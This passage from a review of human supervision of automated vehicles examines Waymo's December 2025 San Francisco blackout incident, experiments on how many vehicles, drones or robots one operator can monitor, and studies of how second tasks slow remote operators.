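The 2019 study also found that the size of a batch of simultaneous requests affects performance more than the rate at which batches arrive. The requests in each batch went to many human helpers and concerned the same vehicle, which makes the answers safer. But the study concluded that rapid bursts of requests may act much like batches, and this is more relevant to a fleet in which many vehicles need help at about the same time.

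### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had hundreds of driverless cars in the area. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote operator to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait until someone answers. Waymo explained a few days later, in its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that it had introduced these checks out of caution when it first deployed the cars, and that they had worked well in smaller outages.

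The first traffic lights failed at about noon. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars had no notable trouble with dark lights for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars began sending operators far more requests for confirmation than usual. Operators took longer to respond, and some cars stood still at intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking the cars or bringing them back more quickly.

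City records show trouble before then. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that the first firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., found a Waymo car blocking traffic, and had to spend time moving it so other crews could get through. City dispatchers were calling the company's hotline for emergency services from about 3 p.m.

In the worst recorded delay, a disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance that had been sent out at 5:14 p.m., and the ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. City staff called the company's hotline at 5:28 to ask it to move the car, and again at 5:55 to ask when its field team would arrive. At 5:32, the fire department sent crews to another fire, and a Waymo car blocked one of them as well. A dispatcher who was on hold with the company at 5:45 was still on hold at 5:53.

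Over about five hours, dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, lasting more than two and a half hours in total. One call took 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The city's emergency line was receiving about 40% more calls than on an average day, so the dispatchers could hardly spare the time. According to a summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo told a hearing in March 2026 that it blamed the surge in remote assistance requests for slowing both the hotline and help to vehicles. The dispatchers' calls came at the same time as the vehicle requests, although answering the emergency services might look like a harmless related duty to add on a quiet day.

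Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. Waymo at first refused to give this number, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Many cars must have stopped more than once, although some later accounts reported 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo pointed out that ordinary congestion and other drivers' behaviour caused some of the stops. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it after the rest.

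The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections, so they could handle most of them. The difficulty arose because a minority of cautious requests, each perhaps quick to answer, arrived together. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that the company had 70 remote staff for a national fleet of about 3,000 at the time of the hearing. Waymo has not disclosed how many of them were on duty that evening or how many requests they received, so outsiders cannot calculate how overloaded they were.

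Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The timeline supports him, since Waymo had almost five hours between the first lights going dark and the surge. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's representatives said at the March hearing that the company had wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that the electricity company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. Suspending the service did not by itself clear cars already stuck, and city records show the most reports of trouble between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering rides.

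Lost connections may have made things worse. Axios, in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks. A car without a connection can't receive help however many operators are free, and a driver stuck behind it can't tell it from a car waiting for an operator. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, raised this possibility soon after the event, along with two others: the cars may have rejected the operators' suggestions, or the company may have been bad at deciding which requests to answer first. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. In that case the order of the answers matters, because a car at the back of a jam can't move until the one in front does.

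Waymo told the regulator that the volume of requests caused the delays, and did not mention lost connections. Since nearly all the stopped cars eventually drove on by themselves, a complete and lasting loss of contact can't have been the main problem. Shorter or local losses are possible, but the backlog, which Waymo acknowledged, is much better established.

Most of Waymo's changes aim to prevent requests or to spot a surge sooner. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights now triggers an internal alert. Staff can mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they request fewer confirmations. Waymo also told the hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training, set up a system for prioritizing problems, and improved its ability to bring in extra staff, though it would not say how many.

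Marking a blackout does little to help with other events that affect many cars at once. In July 2026, Barmann reported in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026) that Waymo cars had made a holiday traffic jam in San Francisco worse. On 18 November, several cars caused jams because they could not get through flooded streets, and the company paused its service, Campbell reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Before the next storms, Waymo stopped all service in the city from 4 a.m. on 23 November, with no date for its return, according to Barmann's *Monday Morning Headlines* (2026).

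## How many automated vehicles have people managed to supervise in experiments?

The fan-out formula depends on how long a supervisor spends helping each machine. Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell of Coventry University excluded that time by testing how many driverless cars people could watch if somebody else did the helping. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), their paper, reports that earlier estimates of how many vehicles one person can handle range from two to 12. It attributes most of the disagreement to experiments that mixed watching with helping, since some kinds of help take much longer and are much harder than others.

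### Watching three to nine cars

In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), 24 experienced drivers who had done little monitoring work each completed four 15-minute trials, watching three, five, seven and nine simulated cars drive around a suburban area modelled on Coventry. A 50-inch screen, divided equally among the cars, showed the view ahead of each car, a timer that ran while it stood still, and a message giving the reason for the stop. Each car also had a coloured border that turned amber once the car had been still for ten seconds, and red if the car could not determine whether it would be able to move again.

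The cars stopped now and then, for about 20 seconds on average. Participants had to ignore harmless stops, such as those at traffic lights. If a car was stuck or was no longer driving itself, they had to pass it to an imaginary colleague. About once every ten minutes, each car made a longer stop designed to tempt people to intervene, for instance by staying put after the light had turned green. These stops lasted 51 seconds on average.

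People were most aware of the situation with five cars and monitored best with five to seven. With three, they tended to micromanage, calling for help that the cars did not need. Coventry University's press release *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) gives an average response time of 13 seconds. That is quick enough for a car stuck behind a parked van, but a car at 30 miles per hour covers about 175 metres in that time. Every event involved a stopped car, so the experiment doesn't show how many moving cars people can watch for dangerous driving.

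Both accounts support up to seven cars, but they conflict over nine. According to the paper's abstract, people could temporarily manage surges of up to nine without a significant loss of performance. The press release says that performance was steady from five to seven cars but "dropped considerably" at nine, and it recommends no more than five. Both could be true if scores fell noticeably but the drop varied too much among the 24 people to be statistically significant, though neither account says so. The paper is the better source, but a drop that fails a significance test can still matter for safety.

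The word "surge" also overstates what the experiment tested. Participants watched nine cars for a whole trial, and nobody who had five cars suddenly received four more. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) did test sudden changes. Its 34 participants watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones, in which one drone vanished, and tried to name its colour. They were less accurate when the swarm had just grown by eight drones than when the previous clip had shown the same number. Changes of two or four drones had no clear effect on accuracy. An operator who receives all of an absent colleague's vehicles at once might also be less accurate at first, though such short clips can't show how long this would last.

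The Coventry cars made the task easier by explaining their behavior. Participants helped 92% of the time when a car requested it, and left the car alone 94% of the time when it didn't. More than half of the needless interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out, when participants received no updates on their progress and began to suspect a fault. The longer a car stood still, the more often participants intervened, whether or not it needed help.

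Bogg and Birrell also left out the amber border during one long stop in each trial, expecting people to overlook more cars in trouble. Instead, people intervened more often, whether the stop was harmless or doubtful. The border had apparently reassured them that the car had detected it was standing still. The figure of five to seven therefore applies to cars that report their own condition correctly. A car that stopped because of a fault it couldn't detect might show the same border.

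Other research suggests a lower limit. Shoffner and Feng (2024), in *Simultaneous Remote Monitoring of Multiple Automated Vehicles*, found that people detected automation failures about as accurately with two vehicles as with one, but had a higher workload. In the NC State press release *How a New System Could Help the Remote Drivers*, Feng says that operators monitor two vehicles very well but do significantly worse with four. The release doesn't identify the study that tested four vehicles, so readers can't tell whether those vehicles explained their stops as Coventry's did.

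### When the supervisor also has to act

In *Remote Monitoring and Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Kalamkar, Biener and colleagues (2023) copied a control station that the car-parts maker Valeo uses for four vehicles. Sixteen people watched maps, vehicle data and camera pictures on screens and had to call out when they saw a traffic jam on a vehicle's route, a nearly empty battery or a frozen picture. In each 15-minute trial, 18 of these alerts appeared for five seconds each, mixed with 18 similar changes that people had to ignore.

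People missed 25% of the alerts when they only monitored and 51.7% when they also drove a simulated vehicle remotely. These figures average the results from ordinary screens and a virtual reality copy of them. People missed somewhat more alerts in virtual reality, but driving raised the miss rate by about the same amount in both. One participant coped by looking for alerts only while waiting at red lights.

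People responded to the alerts they noticed in 3.46 seconds when driving and 3.27 seconds when not, a difference that could be due to chance. Kalamkar and colleagues advise against having one person drive and monitor at the same time, which is already done commercially in Germany. Their experiment had no trial with driving alone, so it couldn't measure how much monitoring harmed the driving.

Remote assistance makes it easier to supervise several vehicles at once, because each vehicle steers itself between instructions. In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 people guided simulated vehicles through motorway roadworks that the vehicles could not handle alone. Between one and four vehicles sent help requests at the same time, and the participant had 120 seconds to get them all through. The number of missed requests rose with the number of vehicles, more steeply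 with some controls than with others.

With one set of controls, people chose among paths the vehicle suggested. With a second, they clicked a series of points for it to follow, and with a third, they drew its path with the mouse. At the standard zoom, guiding one vehicle safely took at least three choices, seven points or ten drawn paths. Four vehicles therefore needed at least 12 choices (one every ten seconds) or 40 drawn paths (one every three seconds). People missed far more requests when drawing, and the difference was largest with four vehicles.

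Participants also guided the vehicles less accurately. Averaged over the route, vehicles strayed about 17% farther from the middle of their lanes when two asked for help than when one did, and 25% farther when four did. Average workload rose from 5.5 to 9.5 on a 20-point scale. Colley and colleagues reasonably conclude that people can handle several requests at once, but with degraded performance. The participants had no experience of remote operation, but the simulation also lacked the video delay of a real connection.

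In the Swedish HAVOC project, which Colley and colleagues describe, 15 employees of the truck maker Scania each monitored ten simulated automated trucks in a session of about an hour and a half. They dealt with five events, two of which required driving a truck remotely. In one event, a bathtub was lying in the road, and the operator only had to approve a route around it. In another, a sensor failed and the operator had to order a safe stop.

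Participants managed the tasks and thought they could monitor ten trucks without trouble, provided nothing else went wrong at the same time. Several people still missed incoming alarms, even though the experimenters triggered the events themselves. The researchers chose the number ten, and nobody tried the same work with five or 20 trucks. The trial shows that the job is possible when problems occur one at a time, but not how many trucks a person could supervise when several occur at once.

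### Drones, robot swarms and software agents

Experiments with drones have used larger fleets. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave six experienced drone pilots a headset that displayed a miniature city with 5, 10 or 15 simulated drones inspecting its buildings. During seven-minute missions, the pilots launched drones, changed their routes, and took manual control of any that lost their GPS position and needed help. Three times in each mission, the researchers paused the simulation and gave the pilots a SAGAT test, with questions such as how many drones had stopped and why.

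| Number of drones | Awareness of drones' safety (0 to 1) | Inspection points covered per drone | Points covered by the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 39.6 | 198 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 38.2 | 382 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 32.1 | about 482 |

An employer interested in output would choose 15 drones. Output per drone fell at that size, but perhaps partly because the fleet was running out of work, with only 532 points to inspect. However, the pilots' knowledge of which drones were in trouble had already dropped by about a quarter with ten. Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can supervise five to ten drones while maintaining awareness. Their figures support five much better than ten, though six pilots are too few to set a firm limit. One licensed pilot called five comfortable and ten "pushing it", and would fly 15 only in a simulator.

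Adding drones also changed how the pilots worked. With five drones, they could rearrange routes to finish the smaller buildings first, but with 15, several left the routes alone and intervened only when something went wrong. A count of completed inspections would not show this change.

NASA researchers heard a similar worry from people who supervise aircraft, according to Aerospace America. Operators who looked at static mock-ups of a display for ten aircraft expected it to reduce their attention significantly. The researchers concluded that going from four aircraft to ten would "fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new interface. These were opinions based on the mock-ups, and performance was not measured.

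The largest numbers come from OFFSET, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied workload in OFFSET's field exercises at army training sites built to resemble towns. The last exercise involved more than 100 vehicles. Another report from the programme, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), describes an exercise to test whether a single operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

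Adams told Oregon State University that a commander chose a "play", like a quarterback in American football, and made small adjustments while the vehicles carried it out. One decision could thus direct many robots, so supervising 100 machines this way was different from supervising five separately, as a Coventry participant did. The commanders reported their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes, and in the final exercise they also wore physiological sensors.

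Those measurements qualify the claim that one person can supervise 100 robots. According to Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, the commanders' estimated workload frequently crossed the overload threshold, though only for a few minutes at a time, and they still completed their missions. A swarm can often complete a mission even if some robots fail. A bus service can't accept such failures, because the passengers on each bus need that bus to be safe.

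People now also supervise groups of AI programs, especially agents that write software. *ParallelPilot* (2026) tested an interface for coordinating several coding agents at once. People ran 3.25 agents on average with it, compared with 2.31 without it. These figures show how many agents people chose to run, which may be more or fewer than they could check properly. Coding agents can also usually wait for an answer, whereas a waiting vehicle may block a road, so even a good measure of how many agents people can supervise would be weak evidence about vehicles.

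### Why the numbers disagree

The experiments tested very different jobs, and each had its own idea of success.

| Experiment | Machines at once | Length of a trial | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coventry cars (Bogg and Birrell) | 3 to 9 | 15 minutes | Passing on cars in trouble and leaving the others alone |
| Valeo-style station (Kalamkar and colleagues) | 4 | 15 minutes | Naming a brief visual alert within 7 seconds |
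| Roadworks (Colley and colleagues) | 1 to 4 requests | 2 minutes | Getting every vehicle through in time |
| HAVOC trucks | 10 | About 90 minutes for the session | Resolving five staged events |
| Inspection drones (Xu and colleagues) | 5 to 15 | 7 minutes | Knowing the fleet's condition and covering many inspection points |
| OFFSET swarm (Adams and colleagues) | More than 100 | Exercises over several days | Completing the mission |

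A simple calculation shows how much depends on the time a person has to notice a problem. Suppose a supervisor looks at each vehicle's picture for two seconds in turn and always recognises a problem that is visible. With *n* vehicles, a full round takes 2*n* seconds, and each picture goes unwatched for 2(*n* − 1) of them. A problem that lasts *d* seconds escapes notice if it begins and ends in the unwatched time. When the problem is shorter than that time, the share of problems missed is

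(2(*n* − 1) − *d*) / 2*n*.

The formula predicts that a supervisor will miss 12.5% of five-second alerts with four vehicles and 61% with nine. It also predicts that a stop of 51 seconds, the average for Coventry's longer stops, will always be noticed if there are fewer than 27 vehicles. Kalamkar and colleagues' participants missed twice as many alerts as the formula predicts for four vehicles, presumably because people don't look around as evenly as it assumes and some of the changes were hard to see. Even so, the calculation helps explain why four vehicles were too many in one experiment while seven were manageable in another.

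More reliable vehicles reduce the work of helping much more than the work of watching. A supervisor of five Coventry cars faced a tempting stop about every two minutes. If each car made such a stop only once an hour, 30 cars would produce them at the same rate. But looking at each of the 30 videos for two seconds would take the supervisor a minute.

*Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) calculated that one supervisor who watches only merges on American highways could cover between 18 and 66 vehicles, depending on the assumptions. This supposes that the vehicles need a human at no other time. Even the lower figure assumes that merges reach the supervisor one after another, without gaps or delays. Keeping the supervisor busy less than 70% of the time would reduce that figure from 18 vehicles to 12. No people took part, so the calculation also leaves out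 the time a person needs to understand each new scene.

Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2026) note in their review, *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, that some commercial plans give one operator more than 30 vehicles, and they see a widening gap between such plans and what may be appropriate for people. None of the road-vehicle experiments above tested anything close to 30. Such a plan could work only if the operator responded to the vehicles' requests instead of watching them. The number of vehicles one person could handle would then depend on the queue of requests, and safety would depend on whether each vehicle detected its own problems. The Coventry result can neither justify nor refute such a plan, because it measured a different job.

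How independent the machines are can raise or lower the number one person can supervise. When swarm robots follow a common plan, one command can replace many. Road vehicles in the same area can need help all at once, as they did in the San Francisco power cut and at the roadworks, whereas the HAVOC trucks had their problems one at a time. In an example from NC State's release, an operator watching two cars close to each other is at greater risk of an accident if a third vehicle behaves erratically and unexpectedly affects both.

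The type of vehicle affects a supervisor's awareness and workload even when there is only one to monitor. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 people watch a single simulated vehicle while others converged on it. People rated their awareness lower and their workload higher when the vehicle was a drone than when it was a car. Hazards could approach the drone from 14 positions at three heights, but the car from eight positions on the ground. A vest that vibrated to indicate the hazards' locations improved people's ratings of their own awareness without adding workload.

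A better display doesn't always prevent misses, though. In a second experiment, Kalamkar and colleagues rearranged the monitoring information to fit on one 56-inch screen. People responded about 10% faster than with the original layout, but the share of alerts they missed did not change significantly. Responding faster to the alerts they notice is useful, but it is a poor reason to give people a fifth vehicle to supervise.

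Most of the trials were also much shorter than a working shift and packed with events. The longest unbroken watch in the Coventry experiment was 15 minutes. Staying alert in the eighth hour of a quiet shift is a different task from waiting for a test event that is at most a few minutes away. Training could work in the opposite direction, since most participants in the road-vehicle experiments were new to the job, and practised operators might manage more vehicles in the same time.

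## What happens when remote operators are given a second task?

Phone calls and dispatching are a different kind of work from assisting more vehicles. As a stand-in for such duties, Schrank and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) used a memory task in which people kept track of spoken digits while helping simulated shuttle buses. The researchers concluded that it is "questionable" whether operators can take on any duties beyond assisting vehicles. Their study offers some of the most direct evidence on the subject, but that evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests.

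### Remembering digits while helping a shuttle

The 34 participants had the engineering or technical qualifications that German law requires of people who supervise driverless vehicles. They were 23 to 31 years old, and about six in ten had experience monitoring technical systems, such as aircraft or pumps. Most had never used an automated vehicle.

Participants sat at a desk with seven screens, which showed video from the shuttle, its technical state, incoming requests and a map. Each request concerned the puddle or parked vehicle described earlier, or a closed road, for which participants chose a new route. Each came with a suggested action, such as giving clearance. The experimenter had taken participants through each kind of request step by step beforehand.

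The memory task was the n-back task. A voice read out a digit every five seconds, and participants said "correct" if it matched an earlier one and "incorrect" if it didn't. They compared each digit with the one just before it in the 1-back version and with the one two places back in the 2-back version. If the voice read out 4, 7, 4, the last digit would be a match only in the 2-back version. The 2-back version is harder because people have to hold two digits in mind and update them with each new one.

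Participants had instructions to give the shuttle priority but not to neglect the digits. The table shows averages over the three kinds of request.

| Measure | No second task | With 1-back | With 2-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to accept a request | 7.0 seconds | 6.2 seconds | 6.1 seconds |
| Time to complete it after accepting | 43.5 seconds | 40.6 seconds | 47.4 seconds |
| Self-rated awareness (SART, −5 to 13) | 7.6 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
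| Workload (NASA-TLX, 1 to 21) | 6.5 | 8.7 | 10.3 |
| Correct digit comparisons out of 30 | – | 29.7 | 28.3 |

Workload rose with each version of the task but stayed below the middle of the scale, and people got nearly all the digits right.

Operators' time to accept a request did not change significantly, but their time to complete one did. Schrank and colleagues explain that accepting a request takes a single familiar click, which needs little thought. Solving the problem in the request draws on the same mental capacity as remembering digits, as multiple resource theory would predict.

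### How much did the digits cost?

The only statistically significant difference in completion time was that people took 6.8 seconds longer with 2-back than with 1-back. They took 3.9 seconds longer with 2-back than with no second task, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 seconds faster to 9.3 seconds slower. Employers would care most about this second comparison, and the result is consistent with anything from no slowdown to a substantial one.

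The second task may have slowed people down more than the results suggest, because everyone handled the requests without the digits first and so had more practice by the time the digits were added. Practice would explain why people were about three seconds faster with 1-back than with no second task. It can't easily explain the difference between 1-back and 2-back, because the researchers balanced the order of those two. If 1-back didn't slow people down, practice made them about three seconds faster and 2-back slowed them by about seven seconds, or 17%. If 1-back did slow them down, the effect of 2-back was larger still.

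Practice may also have hidden a delay in accepting requests. People accepted them almost a second faster with either version of the digit task, though remembering digits seems unlikely to speed anyone up. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but *Multimodal Assessment of Mental Workload During Automated Vehicle Remote Assistance* (2025), a second analysis of the same experiment with 37 participants, found a significant effect of the second task on how long people took to start on a request.

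The request also came 25 seconds into each combined trial, so participants could expect it. An operator who is on the phone and has had no requests for an hour might take longer to accept one.

Seven extra seconds hardly matter for a single stopped shuttle, but they can make waits much longer in a queue. Suppose an operator gets 60 requests an hour and does a second task during all of them. If each request takes 47 seconds instead of 41, utilisation rises from 68% to 78%. In the simple queue described earlier, the average wait almost doubles, from about 88 seconds to about 170. This assumes that the second task takes up no time between requests.

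The fall in self-rated awareness is harder to interpret. SART partly measures workload, and the researchers chose the 2-back task because it is demanding. The score was 1.65 points lower with the 2-back task than with no second task, and a rise of the same size in rated demand would account for the whole difference. The experiment didn't include freeze-and-ask questions, which could have shown whether awareness itself fell.

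Physical measurements support the finding that the digits made the work harder. According to *Multimodal Assessment*, people's pupils were wider with 2-back than with 1-back or no second task. Their skin conductance, which rises with stress, was higher with either version than with no second task. The order of the trials might partly explain this increase, since skin conductance did not differ significantly between 1-back and 2-back.

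The researchers hope to use such signals to adjust an operator's work automatically. Their model correctly identified whether someone was doing a second task 77% of the time. But two thirds of the trials included one, so always predicting "yes" would have been right 67% of the time.

Neither analysis used a count of wrong decisions as a main measure, and response times can't show whether a decision was wrong. After the rehearsals, everyone also knew that the puddle was harmless. In *The Teleoperation of Highly Automated Vehicles*, Nick and Deml (2025) plan an experiment that would measure mistakes by comparing the paths people draw with ideal ones and counting errors such as leaving the road or drawing a path through an obstacle. Their plan has no second task, but the same measures could show whether a second task makes operators more error-prone as well as slower.

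### Should other staff handle the extra duties?

Schrank and colleagues argue that if a second task slows people down on easy, well-rehearsed requests, it will do more harm on complex or new ones. They therefore recommend separate roles, with other staff handling dispatching and passenger information. Operators would start with a few duties and gradually take on more, while the employer monitored the effects on safety and performance.

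The experiment included no complex or unfamiliar requests, so its results can't confirm this prediction. They allow a rough check, because the three kinds of request took different amounts of time. Compared with 1-back, 2-back added 4.5 seconds (15%) to clearing the puddle, 7.1 seconds (15%) to guiding the shuttle around the parked vehicle and 8.7 seconds (19%) to choosing a new route. The increase in seconds was larger for the longer requests, but the percentage increases were similar. There was no clear statistical evidence that the effect of the second task depended on the kind of request.

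Another DLR experiment gives better evidence about complexity, though it didn't include a second task. In *Understanding Effects and Physiological Correlates of Operator Workload Across Remote Assistance Scenarios*, Walocha, Valerio and colleagues (2025) varied how often requests came and how complex they were. People took longer and made more errors when the workload was high. But they did worst on several measures when requests were complex and rare, so giving an operator less to do isn't necessarily safer.

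Schrank and colleagues also regard the interference they measured as a lower limit, because participants heard the digits but saw the traffic, and two tasks that use the same sense should interfere more. This argument is good for reading messages or watching a second vehicle's video, but less convincing for phone calls, which use hearing and speech as the digit task did. Calls might interfere less than the digits because an operator can ask a caller to wait, whereas the digits kept coming every five seconds. They might also interfere more, because the operator has to understand what the caller wants, and the digits needed no understanding.

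Separate roles are therefore a reasonable precaution, but the experiment doesn't show that they are necessary. It didn't test dispatching or passenger calls, and the lighter version of the digit task had no measurable negative effect.

The researchers are more optimistic about extra vehicles. They cautiously suggest that one operator could assist several, as long as only one needs help at a time. They support this with the example of the robotaxi company Cruise, which had one remote assistant for about 15 to 20 vehicles. However, this is little evidence of safety, since it only shows what one company was willing to do.

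Requests will sometimes coincide in a fleet of that size. If 20 vehicles each ask for help once an hour at random times, and each request takes 43 seconds, the operator is busy 24% of the time, so about a quarter of new requests will arrive while the operator is working on another. The operator can still deal with one vehicle at a time by making the others wait.

### Recognising why a train needs help

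Remote train operators may also have idle time, because they would take over only when the automation can't handle a situation. *Vermeidung von Monotonie am Tele-Tf-Arbeitsplatz* (Thomas-Friedrich, Bassin and colleagues, 2024) collected ideas for duties that could keep the job from becoming monotonous. *Situation Awareness in Remote Train Operation* (Schackmann, Dreßler and colleagues, 2025) then tested how a second task affects what operators notice after a takeover request.

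The online experiment had 160 participants, 28 of whom were working train drivers. Each participant completed two blocks. Between takeover requests, they watched a simulated remote-operation display in one block and did a demanding visual search task in the other.

Each block included four takeover requests, each followed by a ten-second video of the display. Participants had to work out the reason for the request in the first five seconds. The reason could appear in the front camera picture, the train's technical data or a notification window. The screen then went blank, and participants reported the reason. Once in each block, they also took a SAGAT test covering 16 pieces of information about the situation.

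On average, people recognised 5.3 of the eight reasons. The search task multiplied the odds of recognising a reason (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 0.66. For someone with a 70% chance of recognising a reason without the search task, the task would lower that chance to about 61%, or roughly one more missed reason in every 11 requests.

Yet SAGAT scores were about 5.5 percentage points higher in the block with the search task, or slightly less than one extra correct answer out of 16.

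Both results can be true because the two measures test different things. To recognise the reason for a request, a person must find one important item within seconds of leaving the search task. Someone still turning their attention to the train may miss it, but still take in the speed and the number of tracks during the rest of the video. Schackmann and colleagues suggest that the search task kept people alert, so they took in more of the scene, but that switching tasks impaired their performance in the first few seconds.

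In the thesis behind the study, *Remote Operation in Teleoperated Railways*, Schackmann (2025) relates this to the levels of situation awareness. The search task may have helped people perceive what was there but made them worse at understanding what it meant. This is plausible, but the researchers had not expected SAGAT scores to rise, so a new experiment would have to test the explanation.

The missed reasons matter more for safety. A total SAGAT score can hide them because every answer counts equally. An operator who knows the number of tracks but has overlooked a brake fault is in a worse position than one who knows only about the fault.

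How the system asked for help mattered more than the search task. Half the conditions used a plain warning tone, and the other half used requests that guided people's attention to the most critical part of the display. Guidance improved recognition with an odds ratio of 2.18, which would raise a 70% chance of recognition to about 84%. It helped whether or not people had been doing the search task, and it didn't significantly reduce their wider awareness.

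If the two effects multiply, someone who is interrupted during the search task but gets a guided request has a 77% chance of recognising the reason for it, compared with 70% for someone who was watching all along and hears only a tone. A guided request might therefore offset the effect of some additional tasks. But the system can guide attention only to a problem it has identified correctly. With the shuttle and the puddle, it would have directed the operator to an obstacle that wasn't there.

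Train drivers were no better than other people at recognising the reasons. They scored about six percentage points higher than the others on SAGAT without the search task and 0.6 points higher with it, but these differences could be due to chance. The display was new to everyone, and 28 drivers are too few to rule out a benefit from experience. Still, an employer shouldn't assume that hiring train drivers will protect against the effects of a second task.

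The experiment was also busier than a quiet shift. On a workload scale from 0 to 200, where 100 is ideal, participants averaged 119 when they only watched, which was already too high, and 134 with the search task. Participants only had to name the problem, so the study doesn't show whether they would have dealt with it correctly.

### Reading while a truck drives itself

In *Quantifying the Remote Driver's Interaction with 5G-Enabled Level 4 Automated Vehicles*, Li and colleagues (2024) tested a second task with a real vehicle, a 40-tonne electric truck that carried goods between a logistics company and Nissan's car factory in north-east England. The truck drove itself along part of the route with a safety driver on board. At some points it needed a remote driver to decide whether it should go, and at others it stopped and handed over control. Between requests, the remote drivers either watched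 the road on their screens or read from a handheld tablet.

When drivers had been watching, they took an average of 2.9 seconds after a request to move or speak, and 6.1 seconds to reach a decision or begin driving. When they had been reading, the averages were 8.2 and 10.3 seconds.

Drivers who had been reading started to respond 5.3 seconds later than those who had been watching, but made their decision only 4.2 seconds later, because they took 2.1 seconds to decide after they started responding, compared with 3.2 for those who had been watching. Li and colleagues mention putting the tablet down as one cause of the delay, and drivers may have studied the screens while doing this. They may also have checked the road less carefully before deciding. The response times alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

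The digit task instead slowed people after they had accepted a request. This makes sense, because it left their eyes and hands free but continued while they worked on the problem. The tablet occupied their eyes and hands, but they could put it down. An employer who expects operators to drop a task when a vehicle needs help should therefore measure how long they take to start. If operators have to continue the task, how quickly and accurately they handle the request matters more.

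Recordings of the drivers' eye movements show that they divided their attention between the tablet and the screens, but their occasional glances at the road did not prevent the delay.

Few trained remote drivers were available, and Li and colleagues call for studies with more of them. The results are better evidence that reading causes a delay than of how long the delay would be in another control centre. In this study, the truck had already stopped when it handed over control, so an extra five seconds would mainly hold up the delivery and the traffic behind. Newcastle University's press release *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers’ reaction time* (2024) describes the delay as a significant safety risk, which would be true if a moving vehicle needed urgent help.

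Phil Blythe, one of the researchers, says in the same release that he expects one remote driver to oversee several driverless trucks. That driver might be attending to another truck when a request arrives, and might not be able to leave it as easily as they could put down a tablet.

### Tasks closer to real duties

In a laboratory study of rail signalling, the second task was somewhat closer than digit memory or reading to the duties an employer might add to a monitoring job. Brüngger, Niederhauser and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Monotony in Rail Signaling by Secondary Tasks*, gave 40 people a monitoring task similar to a train traffic controller's. Two groups also had a second task. When a sound came at irregular intervals, they had to find something on a display, do a calculation and say the answer aloud. This task was harder for one group than for the other.

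In one study, people given a calculation as a second task found the work less monotonous, and they showed no clear change in how well they detected events or how fast they reacted. This is mildly reassuring about brief tasks with a definite end. But each group had only about 13 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of performance. The participants also did not have to help a vehicle while they were doing the calculation.

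Remote driving is a much more demanding second task. In the experiment by Kalamkar and colleagues described earlier, people missed about twice as many alerts from other vehicles while driving one remotely. The digit task had much milder effects, so a general rule about whether operators can handle a second task would be of little use to an employer.

Answering passenger calls is among the most likely additional duties for remote operators. *Human Supervision of Autonomous Vehicle Fleet Operations and Associated Passenger Communications* describes control centres that assist vehicles, dispatch them and handle communication from the same place. None of the experiments above included a passenger call, though Schrank and colleagues propose testing conversations over the vehicle's intercom next.

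A call, like the digit task, leaves the operator's eyes free, so the operator might still accept a vehicle's request promptly. Solving the vehicle's problem would probably take longer, because the operator would also have to follow the conversation and think of answers. The extra time and any increase in mistakes would depend on what the passenger wanted.

Calls and vehicle requests are also likely to arrive together. When a shuttle stops unexpectedly, it sends a request, and its passengers want to know what has happened. Other staff could answer timetable questions, but that wouldn't entirely remove the conflict in Germany, where the law that Nick and Deml describe makes the remote operator responsible for contacting passengers after such a stop.

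## What do busy supervisors fail to notice?

When a vehicle doesn't detect its own mistake, it sends no request, so a busy operator has to notice the mistake alone. Experiments since the early 1990s have found that people with other tasks often fail to notice such mistakes, even when they know the automation makes mistakes.

### Watching a machine that usually works

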